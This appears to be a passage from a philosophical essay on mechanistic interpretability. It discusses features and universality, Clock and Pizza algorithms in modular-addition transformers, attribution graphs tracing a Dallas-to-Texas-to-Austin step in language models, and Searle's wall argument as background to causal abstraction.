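A state like this would be meaningful in the sense that it carries information the network uses, and Harding's conditions for representation don't require it to have a name. But it would not yet be meaningful in the sense that people can describe it. *Zoom In* gives an example of a state that people learned to describe. InceptionV1 has units that respond to fine detail on one side and blur on the other, which helps to find the edges of objects in front of an out-of-focus background. Olah and colleagues hadn't expected such a feature and were confused by it at first. They now call these units high-low frequency detectors and find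 them simple.

The new name is useful because we can judge whether it applies to a photograph by looking. "Whatever activates this unit" would also fit every input, but only because it adds nothing to the record of activations. An invented word can therefore pass the input-output test, as long as someone can decide whether it applies to a new input without running the network.

Until somebody finds such a description, the meaningful-steps view implies that the network remains unexplained, however well it predicts. The endpoints-only view implies that an explanation could be complete without one. That is hard to accept if the network has discovered a new physical quantity, because a physicist would most want to know what that quantity is. A defender of the endpoints-only view could reply that the physicist wants an explanation of pendulums, which is different from an explanation of the network.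 But SciNet predicts well because its units track the damping and the spring constant, so an explanation of its success that omits them also leaves out something about the network.

### The three claims in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still talk about features, but they don't agree on what a feature is. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines features as directions, as *Zoom In* did. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* attributes the variety of definitions to real disagreement about the right level at which to analyse networks. Barez and colleagues leave the mathematical form of a feature open, and point out that a language model may encode a concept such as refusal in a complex way across many layers. This disagreement makes it hard to confirm the claim that features are the basic units of networks.

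Researchers still study circuits, but Hu and colleagues describe recent work that builds them from sparse autoencoder features instead of single units. This avoids having to explain why a dog unit also responds to cars, but the circuit then depends on which features the autoencoder happens to find.

Universality is still a hypothesis. In 2020, Olah and colleagues reported finding curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image networks, and called this evidence anecdotal. *Unboxing the Black Box* still expresses hope that studying circuits will lead to a proof. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all networks must develop the same basic features, from a weak version, in which networks with similar tasks, training data and designs develop similar features. It adopts the weak version, which also fits the finding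 that networks learn beds from bedrooms and trees from parks. If only the weak version is true, a label that researchers have carefully justified in one network is a reasonable first guess for a similar network, but they still have to test it there.

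## A small network that adds with sines and cosines

The labels for InceptionV1's units, such as "wheel" and "curve", are words people already used for things in pictures. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses labels from trigonometry to explain a much smaller network. This network adds two whole numbers modulo 113, meaning it gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. A 12-hour clock works modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

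The network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It turns each input number into a list of 128 activations, called an embedding. An attention layer combines the embeddings, using weights that depend on the input, and passes the result to 512 hidden units. The output is a score for each of the 113 possible answers, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score. The input numbers are encoded only as 113 different symbols, so nothing in the encoding shows that 5 comes after 4.

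Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

### Adding by turning

The trained network places the numbers around a circle. For a whole number $k$, called the frequency, let

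$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}.$$

The number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, and its embedding contains the cosine and sine of that angle. The attention layer and the hidden units then combine the two inputs according to the standard identities for adding angles, writing $w$ for $w_k$:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The last layer uses a similar identity to score each possible answer $c$:

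$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

This score is 1 when $c$ is the correct answer, because a whole number of turns leaves a cosine unchanged. The score is lower for every other answer.

We can work out 5 + 4 modulo 7 by hand, with $k = 1$. Each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°, so 5 sits at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The identities give

$$\cos(9w) \approx (-0.223)(-0.901) - (-0.975)(-0.434) \approx -0.22$$
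$$\sin(9w) \approx (-0.975)(-0.901) + (-0.223)(-0.434) \approx 0.97$$

These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, the angle that represents 2. The network doesn't have to subtract 7, because nine steps around the circle end at the same place as two. Here are the scores, with a second frequency added for comparison.

| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with $k = 1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
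| Score with $k = 2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to give 2 the highest score, but adding the second increases its lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give a lead of only about 0.0015. The network adds the scores from five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

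### How well the formula fits

Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a sum of waves, and a random list would need waves of all 56 frequencies. The embeddings contained noticeable amounts of only six, and the later layers made significant use of only five. Nanda and colleagues found that ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of these five key frequencies, reproduced the weights from the hidden units to the scores with an error of less than 0.55%. Along each direction, the hidden activations closely followed $\cos(w(a+b))$ or $\sin(w(a+b))$, which explained 93% to 98% of their variation. The complete formula explained 95% of the variation across more than 1.4 million scores.

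They also removed individual frequencies from the scores. Removing any one of the five key frequencies made the network's error much larger, while removing any other frequency did not increase it. Keeping only the key frequencies reduced the error by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the hidden activations, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

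For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a short formula in sines and cosines of one frequency came close to the unit's activation. In another intervention, Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of these units with the values from the formulas. The error rose by only 3%, and the accuracy didn't change. This intervention applies the input-output test adapted from Searle's principle more strictly than switching a unit on or off does, because the numbers put into the network come from the labels themselves, which here are the formulas.

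When they kept only the parts of those formulas that depend on $a+b$, the error fell by 77%. The changes are tiny in absolute terms, since the network already gave each correct answer a probability close to 1. But if the network does better without the remaining activity, the formula describes how it gets its answers right and leaves out something else it does.

The labels also helped researchers study training. Nanda and colleagues measured how well earlier versions of the network did with only the five key frequencies, and how badly they did on their training pairs without them. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, performance on unseen pairs hardly changed, but the network relied more and more on the five frequencies. Performance on those pairs improved suddenly afterwards, while training was removing what the network had memorised. Barez and colleagues still regard grokking as the setting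 with the most complete demonstration of this method. They also note that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism, then apply them to earlier versions. Someone watching the training as it happened wouldn't have known which five frequencies to follow.

### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called this algorithm the Clock and described a second one, the Pizza. The researchers found the Pizza in transformers with constant attention, which always give the two inputs equal weight. Such an attention layer can average the embeddings but can't multiply them together, which the identities for adding angles require.

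The Pizza starts with the same circle, but then takes the point halfway between $a$ and $b$, which lies inside the circle:

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right),\ \sin\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)\right)$$

Modulo 7 with $k = 1$, the midpoint of 5 and 4 lies at an angle of 231.4°, and so does the midpoint of 6 and 3. For 1 + 1 it lies at 51.4°, exactly opposite. All three sums equal 2, and their midpoints are on one line through the centre. The hidden units then have to double the angle, which brings both halves of the line to 102.9°, the position of 2. They can do this with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is exactly $\cos 2t$ at every multiple of 45° and roughly equal to it in between. The score for $c$ becomes

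$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor depends on how far apart the inputs are. For 5 + 4 it is 0.90, so the winning score hardly changes. For 6 + 3 it is 0.22, because 6 and 3 lie almost opposite each other and their midpoint is near the centre. Both sums still give 2, but a small disturbance is more likely to make the second one wrong.

Zhong and colleagues compared two networks that add modulo 59, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention. They cut the constant-attention network's embeddings down to a single circle and compared its scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. With one circle, the network's accuracy was 33%, and it failed at particular distances between $a$ and $b$, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, its accuracy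 rose to 91%, while the network with ordinary attention reached 100%.

They also trained many networks with attention somewhere between constant and ordinary. According to their measures, networks with attention closer to constant used Pizza, those with attention closer to ordinary used Clock, and the boundary between them was fairly sharp. In wider networks, the change to Clock happened closer to ordinary attention.

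### Inside the hidden layer

Both 2023 papers describe what goes into the hidden layer and what comes out, but neither explains how the layer turns one into the other. Zhong and colleagues ran every input through the network and confirmed that the layer doubles the angle. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how the layer does this in Pizza networks.

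Each hidden unit has its own angle $\phi$. It responds to the midpoint according to $\phi$, and its weights to the scores follow a wave shifted by $2\phi$. The angles of the units are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the units' contributions approximates the area under a curve:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\!\left(0,\ \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right)\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

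Each unit provides one thin rectangle of this area. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the rectangles missed the true area by 3% to 5%.

They also found that the Clock formula fitted a Pizza network's complete scores better than the Pizza formula did, explaining 98% of the variation compared with 86%. Most units also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, which makes up for the Pizza's weakness when the inputs are nearly opposite. Someone who looked only at the scores would have picked the wrong algorithm, so Nanda and colleagues' 95% fit is not, by itself, evidence that their network multiplies like a Clock.

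### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat the Clock and the Pizza as two versions of one strategy. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 113 can't be broken into smaller divisors, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle. Combining several frequencies leaves only one candidate. On this account, two networks can share an algorithm but carry it out differently, just as two programs can search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently.

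Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the pure Clock doesn't occur in practice. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and examined the inputs to the hidden units of one frequency. In a Clock, these inputs should form a circle. In both networks they formed a filled disc, as the midpoints between pairs of points on a circle do. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed a similar pattern.

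Their appendix makes the conclusion less clear-cut. One of Zhong and colleagues' measures still separates networks with ordinary attention from those with constant attention quite strongly, although individual networks overlap. In the networks with ordinary attention, a few hidden units also receive a term that depends on $a+b$, so the attention layer does some of the multiplying. The pure Clock therefore looks wrong as a description of these networks, but whether they use "the same algorithm" as the Pizza depends on how large a difference we are willing to ignore. In either case, the hidden layer's output can still be labelled $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$, apart from the factor that depends on $a-b$.

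In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler network without attention that adds modulo 23. They showed that each unit contributes the correct wave plus some noise, and that the noise largely cancels when the units' angles are evenly spread. The hidden units replace negative numbers with zero, which is the same as averaging a number with its absolute value. After training, they swapped this function for others. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with the number itself or its cube. Their explanation accounts for this, because the part of the function that treats positive and negative numbers alike produces the answer and the rest cancels.

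*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circles a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found waves combined by trigonometric identities in a network that generates images. But only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers passed their strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

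### What the sines and cosines mean

A person asked for 5 + 4 modulo 7 would probably think "nine" and subtract seven. The worked example instead contains −0.22, the cosine of the angle for 2, and has no state for nine and no subtraction step. A clock face is a familiar way to picture this, but at frequency 14 the clock would be unusual, because each number would sit 14 places on from the one before.

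If a state is "meaningful" when people can describe it in words they understand, the answer depends on which people. Someone who holds the meaningful-steps view could more reasonably accept mathematical descriptions, even unfamiliar ones, than insist on the everyday vocabulary of adding. Insisting on that vocabulary would mean saying that nobody has explained one of the best-understood networks there is. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies a transformer that multiplies modulo a prime. Earlier researchers had found no clear pattern in the frequencies such networks use. The paper uses waves in a number's discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number. These waves suit the task because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, though few people would think of multiplying in those terms.

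The states are also meaningful in the sense that they carry information the network uses, and they can even misrepresent. If we turned each of the five cosine and sine pairs forward by the angle that corresponds to adding one, the weights to the scores would give an answer one too high.

It is much harder to say that they have content of their own. Suppose we rename every number modulo 7 as its double, so that 5 becomes 3, 4 becomes 1 and 2 becomes 4. The sum 5 + 4 = 2 becomes 3 + 1 = 4, which is also true, and every other correct sum stays correct too. A wave that had frequency 2 under the old names has frequency 1 under the new ones. McCracken and colleagues use this kind of renaming to compare units of different frequencies. So nothing in the weights or the training pairs determines which symbol means 1. Searle said that there would be no fact about whether a zombie meant water or H2O,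 and here we can prove something similar about 5 and 3. As with NETtalk, people give even the inputs and outputs their meaning.

The Clock and the Pizza reach the same answers by different steps, which counts against anyone who thinks that correct outputs settle what happens inside a network. But defenders of the endpoints-only view can accept that the Clock multiplies while the Pizza takes absolute values. They can also predict that a Pizza network with one circle will fail on nearly opposite numbers. To make that prediction, however, they have to say that a certain state gives the midpoint between $a$ and $b$, and that later layers use it to find the sum. That already gives the state a meaning in the sense of information that the network uses. They can still deny that the state has content of its own, but few researchers who use such labels claim that it does.

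A difficulty for the meaningful-steps view is deciding how small the steps must be. In 2023, the hidden layer's inputs and outputs had been labeled, but the process between them was unexplained, so the explanation of that layer was itself an endpoints-only explanation. Yip and colleagues then explained the process as approximating the area under a curve with rectangles. We learn almost nothing about the sum from a single rectangle, and even less from the multiplications that produce its height.

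## Dallas, Texas, Austin: a two-step answer in a language model

Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably do this in two steps, working out that Dallas is in Texas and then remembering the capital of Texas. The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If the model has an intermediate state that stands for Texas, that state is a strong candidate for a meaningful step.

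The correct answer doesn't show that the model has an internal state representing Texas. It may have memorised from similar sentences in training that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the model's internal computations and concluded that it uses both the intermediate step through Texas and the memorised association.

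### From activations to features

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, like the network that adds modulo 113, but it has many layers of attention and hidden units. Each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. The model's hidden units often have several meanings, as InceptionV1's do, so researchers use a sparse dictionary to look for features. The dictionary contains many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

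A sparse autoencoder learns such a dictionary from the activations $x$ at one point in the network. Leaving out constants, it computes

$$f = g(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f$$

where $f$ lists how active each feature is, $g$ sets low values to zero, and $\hat{x}$ is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild $x$. Training penalises both the difference between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ and the amount of activity in $f$.

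An autoencoder shows which features are present at one point but not how a layer turned its input into its output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda therefore explored transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input. Researchers can replace the layer with a transcoder and then follow how one feature affects another.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the running total at one layer, but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

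$$a^{\ell} = g(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\,a^{k}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the running total that layer $\ell$ takes as input, $a^{\ell}$ lists the activations of the features at that layer, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of that layer's hidden units. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each word or piece of a word.

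### From features to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues replace all the hidden units with the transcoder, keep the attention layers, and call the result a replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so it often gives a different answer from the original model.

To study one prompt, they therefore fix the attention weights at the values the original model used on that prompt, and add an error term at each layer to correct the transcoder's errors. The result matches all the original's activations and outputs on that prompt exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the match is exact because the error terms absorb everything the transcoder misses. It would be just as exact, then, if the features were poor.

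With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features. Feature $s$ contributes

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

to feature $t$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between them on this prompt. Some invented numbers for a feature that promotes the answer "Austin" show how this works:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution to "say Austin" |
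|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |
| "Say a capital" | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| "Dallas" | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Error term | | | 1 |

Suppose the activation of "Texas" comes entirely from "Dallas", with a weight of 0.8. If we remove "Dallas", the total falls from 10 to 3. One point of that loss is direct and the other six come through "Texas".

An attribution graph records all these contributions for one prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most influential parts. The reduced graph typically has a tenth of the features and error terms and explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

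The researchers then label each remaining feature by looking at texts that activate it and at the words it promotes, and they group features with similar roles by hand. One feature in the "Texas" group responds to text about law and government in Texas, though only its connection with Texas matters much for the question about Dallas.

In the finished diagram, "Dallas" excites "Texas", and "capital" excites "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" together excite "say Austin". The diagram also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", which Lindsey and colleagues interpret as a shortcut.

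### Replacing Texas with California

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening on the original. They finalized the labels and feature groups before measuring any effects. In one set of tests, they inhibited a group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual activations.

When the researchers inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features became less active, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" mostly unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

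Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph, with "California" where "Texas" had been. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. They also tried features for other places, and when the place was not a US state, they sometimes had to activate its features more strongly to change the answer.

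A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain why the model produced "Sacramento". Some later part of the model must be able to use information about which state is involved.

### Does "Texas" pass the input-output test?

The input half of the test, which adapts Searle's principle, checks whether inputs that fit the label produce the state. The "Texas" features respond to texts about Texas, and they are also active for a prompt that mentions Dallas but not Texas. The label therefore has to mean something like "Texas is relevant", not "the word Texas has appeared".

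The Dallas example is only one prompt, but Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried 100 prompts of this kind on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. The middle step was a US state in half of them and a country in the other half. Another language model labelled and grouped the features, and found a group for the right state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the features were there but the labelling model had missed them.

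The labelling model also saw the prompt and the three most likely answers, which could have led it to use the label "Texas". But, as expected, suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely and doubling them made it more likely, even on prompts that Gemma had originally got wrong.

These results and the swap support the output half of the test. But a group that meant "get ready to say Austin" would also have made "Austin" more likely. The same problem arose with NETtalk, where the readings "this letter is a vowel" and "produce a vowel" predicted the same change.

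An experiment on another open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, helps distinguish the two labels. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a single hidden unit that promotes naming a capital. By rescaling its activation, they could change the most likely answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions. If the model outputs "Texas" when the unit's influence is weak, it carries information about Texas and not only about what to say next.

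The label predicts the direction of these effects better than their size. Ameisen and colleagues often had to use negative activations to suppress a feature's effect, and activations far above the normal range to introduce a new one. They suspect their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. They also tended to try several layers and report the one with the largest effect.

Some effects inside the model are also less informative than they look. The intervention holds the hidden units' outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer. If "Texas" lies within that range, the calculation guarantees that inhibiting "Dallas" will have the direct effect shown in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, which the procedure does not guarantee.

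### Two thousand swaps

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) carried out the swap on Gemma-2-2B for all 2,450 ordered pairs of different states. They suppressed features for one state and amplified those for another, then checked whether the new state's capital appeared in the model's continuation. It did in 72.8% of pairs, compared with 0.7% when they used the same number of randomly chosen features from the same layers and 4.2% when they chose features for their influence alone.

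But 72.8% overstates the evidence for the middle step. Birardi and Paulo had separate groups of features for the city, the state and the capital, and counted a pair as a success if changing any combination of them worked. When a change at the usual strength failed, they also searched for a better strength. Changing the "capital" group hardly tests the middle step, because that group contains features for the answer itself.

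| Groups changed | New capital appeared |
|---|---|
| City only | 8.3% |
| State only | 24.1% |
| Capital only | 19.8% |
| State and capital | 43.6% |
| All three | 31.5% |

These figures are for a single strength, and weaker amplification often worked better, so 24.1% may be too low. It is still about three times the figure for the city alone, as we would expect if the model used the state to find the capital. But in most pairs, changing the state features at this strength was not enough. The features may be incomplete, the intervention may have disrupted the model, or other routes to the original capital may have remained active.

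### How much the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter. They also say even these cases cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the full replacement model, without any error terms, agreed with the original about the most likely next word. Their best result was 50%, for an 18-layer research model, not Claude 3.5 Haiku. They chose difficult cases, where the original predicted the next word correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Barez and colleagues still gave a figure of about 50% in November 2026. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion weights, but on its own set of prompts, so we can't tell from the two figures how much the method has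 improved.

The features also don't reproduce all of the hidden units' output. Ameisen and colleagues measured a normalised error of about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The missing part appears in a graph as error terms, which influence later features but are themselves unexplained. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, almost everything in the graph at those words was error, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model had refused.

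Holding the attention layers fixed leaves another gap. The model answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended by choosing B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to a feature that is active after the correct option, but not to what made the model recognise 1945 as correct, which is the step most people would want to know about.

A diagram with a few labelled groups leaves out still more. For the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B, Birardi and Paulo examined a public diagram in which people had put 21 features into five groups. Only 30% of the influence from the prompt to the answer passed through those groups. Their own method put 458 features into eight groups and raised this to 53%. The public diagram can therefore be right about the Texas step while omitting most of what affects the answer.

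### A step that belongs to the replacement

A transcoder learns to copy what the hidden units produce, but it may do this by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues checked for such differences by making the same small changes in the original model and in the replacement with error terms. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers. Within a graph, a feature's calculated influence on another feature predicted the effect of removing the first fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72 over 20 prompts.

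They also found a case similar to Dallas in which the steps shown in the graph depend on the type of transcoder. The correct completion of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" is "Denmark". When they gave each layer its own transcoder, the graph contained a chain of "Copenhagen" features, which activated a "Denmark" feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other. The cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated "Copenhagen" features into features in the first layer, so the graph no longer showed this mutual reinforcement. If the reinforcement does occur in the original model, the simpler graph is wrong about the model's steps.

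*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* explains why this might happen. Suppose a model uses "Dallas" to activate "Texas" in an early layer, then uses "Texas" to produce "Austin" in a later one. A cross-layer "Dallas" feature alone can write the output of both layers. Training penalises active features, and this uses one instead of two. In a small logical network whose real steps were known, cross-layer transcoders rewrote several steps as a sum of single steps.

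This bias would tend to hide the "Texas" step, so it gives us no reason to think the transcoder invented that step. It is a better reason to doubt the shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues' evidence for the shortcut is the direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", which a cross-layer transcoder could produce even if the model always used the "Texas" step. The swap supports the two-step route in the original model, but no comparable intervention isolates the direct route.

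*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a possible remedy called Jacobian matching, which penalises wrong outputs and also differences between the derivatives of the transcoder and those of the original. This pushes the transcoder's output to change as the original's does when the input changes slightly, which makes it harder for the transcoder to get the right output by the wrong steps.

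### Finding Texas without a dictionary

In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* examined how GPT-2, an older model, compares the size of numbers, which researchers had already studied. Circuit tracing recovered interesting structure, but there were hints that the transcoder divided the mechanism differently.

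Criticism of sparse dictionaries also grew that year. Arora and colleagues cite work from 2025 showing that simpler methods trained on labelled examples often do better at steering models and at other practical tasks. Dictionaries may split one concept into many narrow features, or a general feature may fail to activate on cases that a more specific one covers. Ameisen and colleagues had found something similar. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. There is evidence that dictionaries trained on random networks can score about as well on standard measures as those trained on real ones.

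Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas question in Llama through the model's own hidden units instead of a dictionary, and found 257 influential units. They selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude. Two units made up the "Texas" group, and suppressing them made the model name the capitals of other states.

This is the best evidence that the Texas step isn't merely a product of transcoders, although it comes from a different model. The labels are still approximate. Of the two units in the "Dallas" group, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. When Arora and colleagues changed the "state" group, the model's top answer stayed the same, so that label failed the output half of the test on this prompt.

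Newer methods also label features using more than the texts that activate them most strongly. Birardi and Paulo compare a feature's activity across several related sentences. On the Dallas prompt, one feature was active at the word "is", so a researcher might have labelled it "is". In the other sentences it was also active at "the" and "as", whenever the next word was "capital", so the better label is "say capital". Patel and colleagues describe another 2026 method, which first groups hidden units by their patterns of influence on one another, without using the words.

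### What the Texas step explains

None of this would persuade Searle that the model has a thought about Texas, since no intervention shows that the model's internal state could become conscious. As with water and H2O, the swap also can't show whether that internal state represents Texas as Texas or as the US state that contains Houston.

On the meaningful-steps view, an explanation should include a step like Texas, but most of the influence on the answer may still be unlabeled. It isn't clear how much of that influence needs a label. Many features in these graphs do routine work, such as detecting that a prompt about addition contains numbers. Leaving them out makes the diagram easier to understand, but the model still depends on them.

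The two-step route and a list of cities and capitals would describe the same behaviour in ordinary use, but they lead to different predictions about further training. This difference offers a response to defenders of the endpoints-only view, who can object that the interventions show only what happens when researchers interfere. Suppose that Texas moved its capital to Waco, and engineers retrained the model only on sentences about "the capital of Texas". If the model uses a shared internal representation of Texas, its answers for Dallas, Houston and El Paso should all change to Waco. If it has memorised a separate answer for each city, those answers should stay the same. If both routes are present, the result would depend on which is stronger, and the answer might change for some cities before others.

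## Fitting any algorithm to any network

Someone who says a language model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin is matching a short procedure to a huge number of activations. With enough freedom in the matching, almost any procedure will fit. Searle gives an extreme example in chapter 9 of *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (pp. 205–212), where he says the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor. The wall has so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any the brain runs.

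Searle gets this result from the way textbooks define computers. A computer only needs parts that somebody can treat as 0s and 1s, and cognitive scientists accept that a group of trained pigeons could be one. Nobody says the same about a carburettor, because it has to produce certain physical effects. Searle points out that people can treat the parts of any object as 0s and 1s.

The problem with the wall is that we can match it to WordStar only for a particular run. Suppose WordStar goes through three states when someone types "a". We record the wall's molecules at three moments and write a dictionary that matches the first record to the first state, the second to the second, and the third to the third. The dictionary is correct for that run. But WordStar would have done something else if the typist had pressed "b". The dictionary has no entry for that, and nothing we could do to the wall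 would count as pressing "b".

The standard reply to Searle is therefore that a system runs a program only if it would also have done what the program requires in other circumstances. Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, reports an anonymous referee's suggestion to distinguish the capacity to implement a program from actually implementing it. The wall may have the capacity to implement a great many programs, because its states can be matched to theirs, but it actually implements one only if it has the right causal interactions.

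Searle accepts this reply. He doesn't think the wall is a serious problem, and he expects a better definition of computation to require "a causal structure sufficient to warrant counterfactuals", claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. His own conclusion is that people assign computation to physical things rather than discover it in them. We might find an object in nature shaped like a chair, but it would be a chair only for someone who used it as one. Endicott notes that Searle could also have used the connection principle to argue that program states aren't mental, but never explicitly does.

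### Swapping one variable

Interpretability researchers have turned the standard reply into a method called causal abstraction. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm, along with a map $\tau$ that translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

$$\tau\big(N(x, i)\big) = A\big(x, \omega(i)\big)$$

for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ under consideration. Here $N(x,i)$ is the network's states when it runs on $x$ with the intervention, $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and $A(x,\omega(i))$ is the values that the algorithm's variables then take. In other words, changing the network and then translating must give the same result as translating the change and then making it in the algorithm.

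The usual intervention is activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner think "interchange intervention" is probably the most neutral of its several names.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task that makes a good example. The network receives four items and has to say whether the first two match each other exactly when the last two do. Their items are lists of four numbers, but letters are easier to read. One algorithm for the task has two variables:

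- $v_1$: do the first two items match?
- $v_2$: do the last two items match?

It answers "yes" if $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the same. The table shows four interchange interventions, with invented answers for the network.

| First input | Second input | Taken from the second | $v_1$, $v_2$ after the swap | Algorithm's answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A A B C | D E F F | $v_1$ | no, no | yes | yes |
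| A A B C | D E F F | $v_2$ | yes, yes | yes | yes |
| A A B B | D E F G | $v_1$ | no, yes | no | no |
| A A B B | D E F F | both | no, yes | no | yes |

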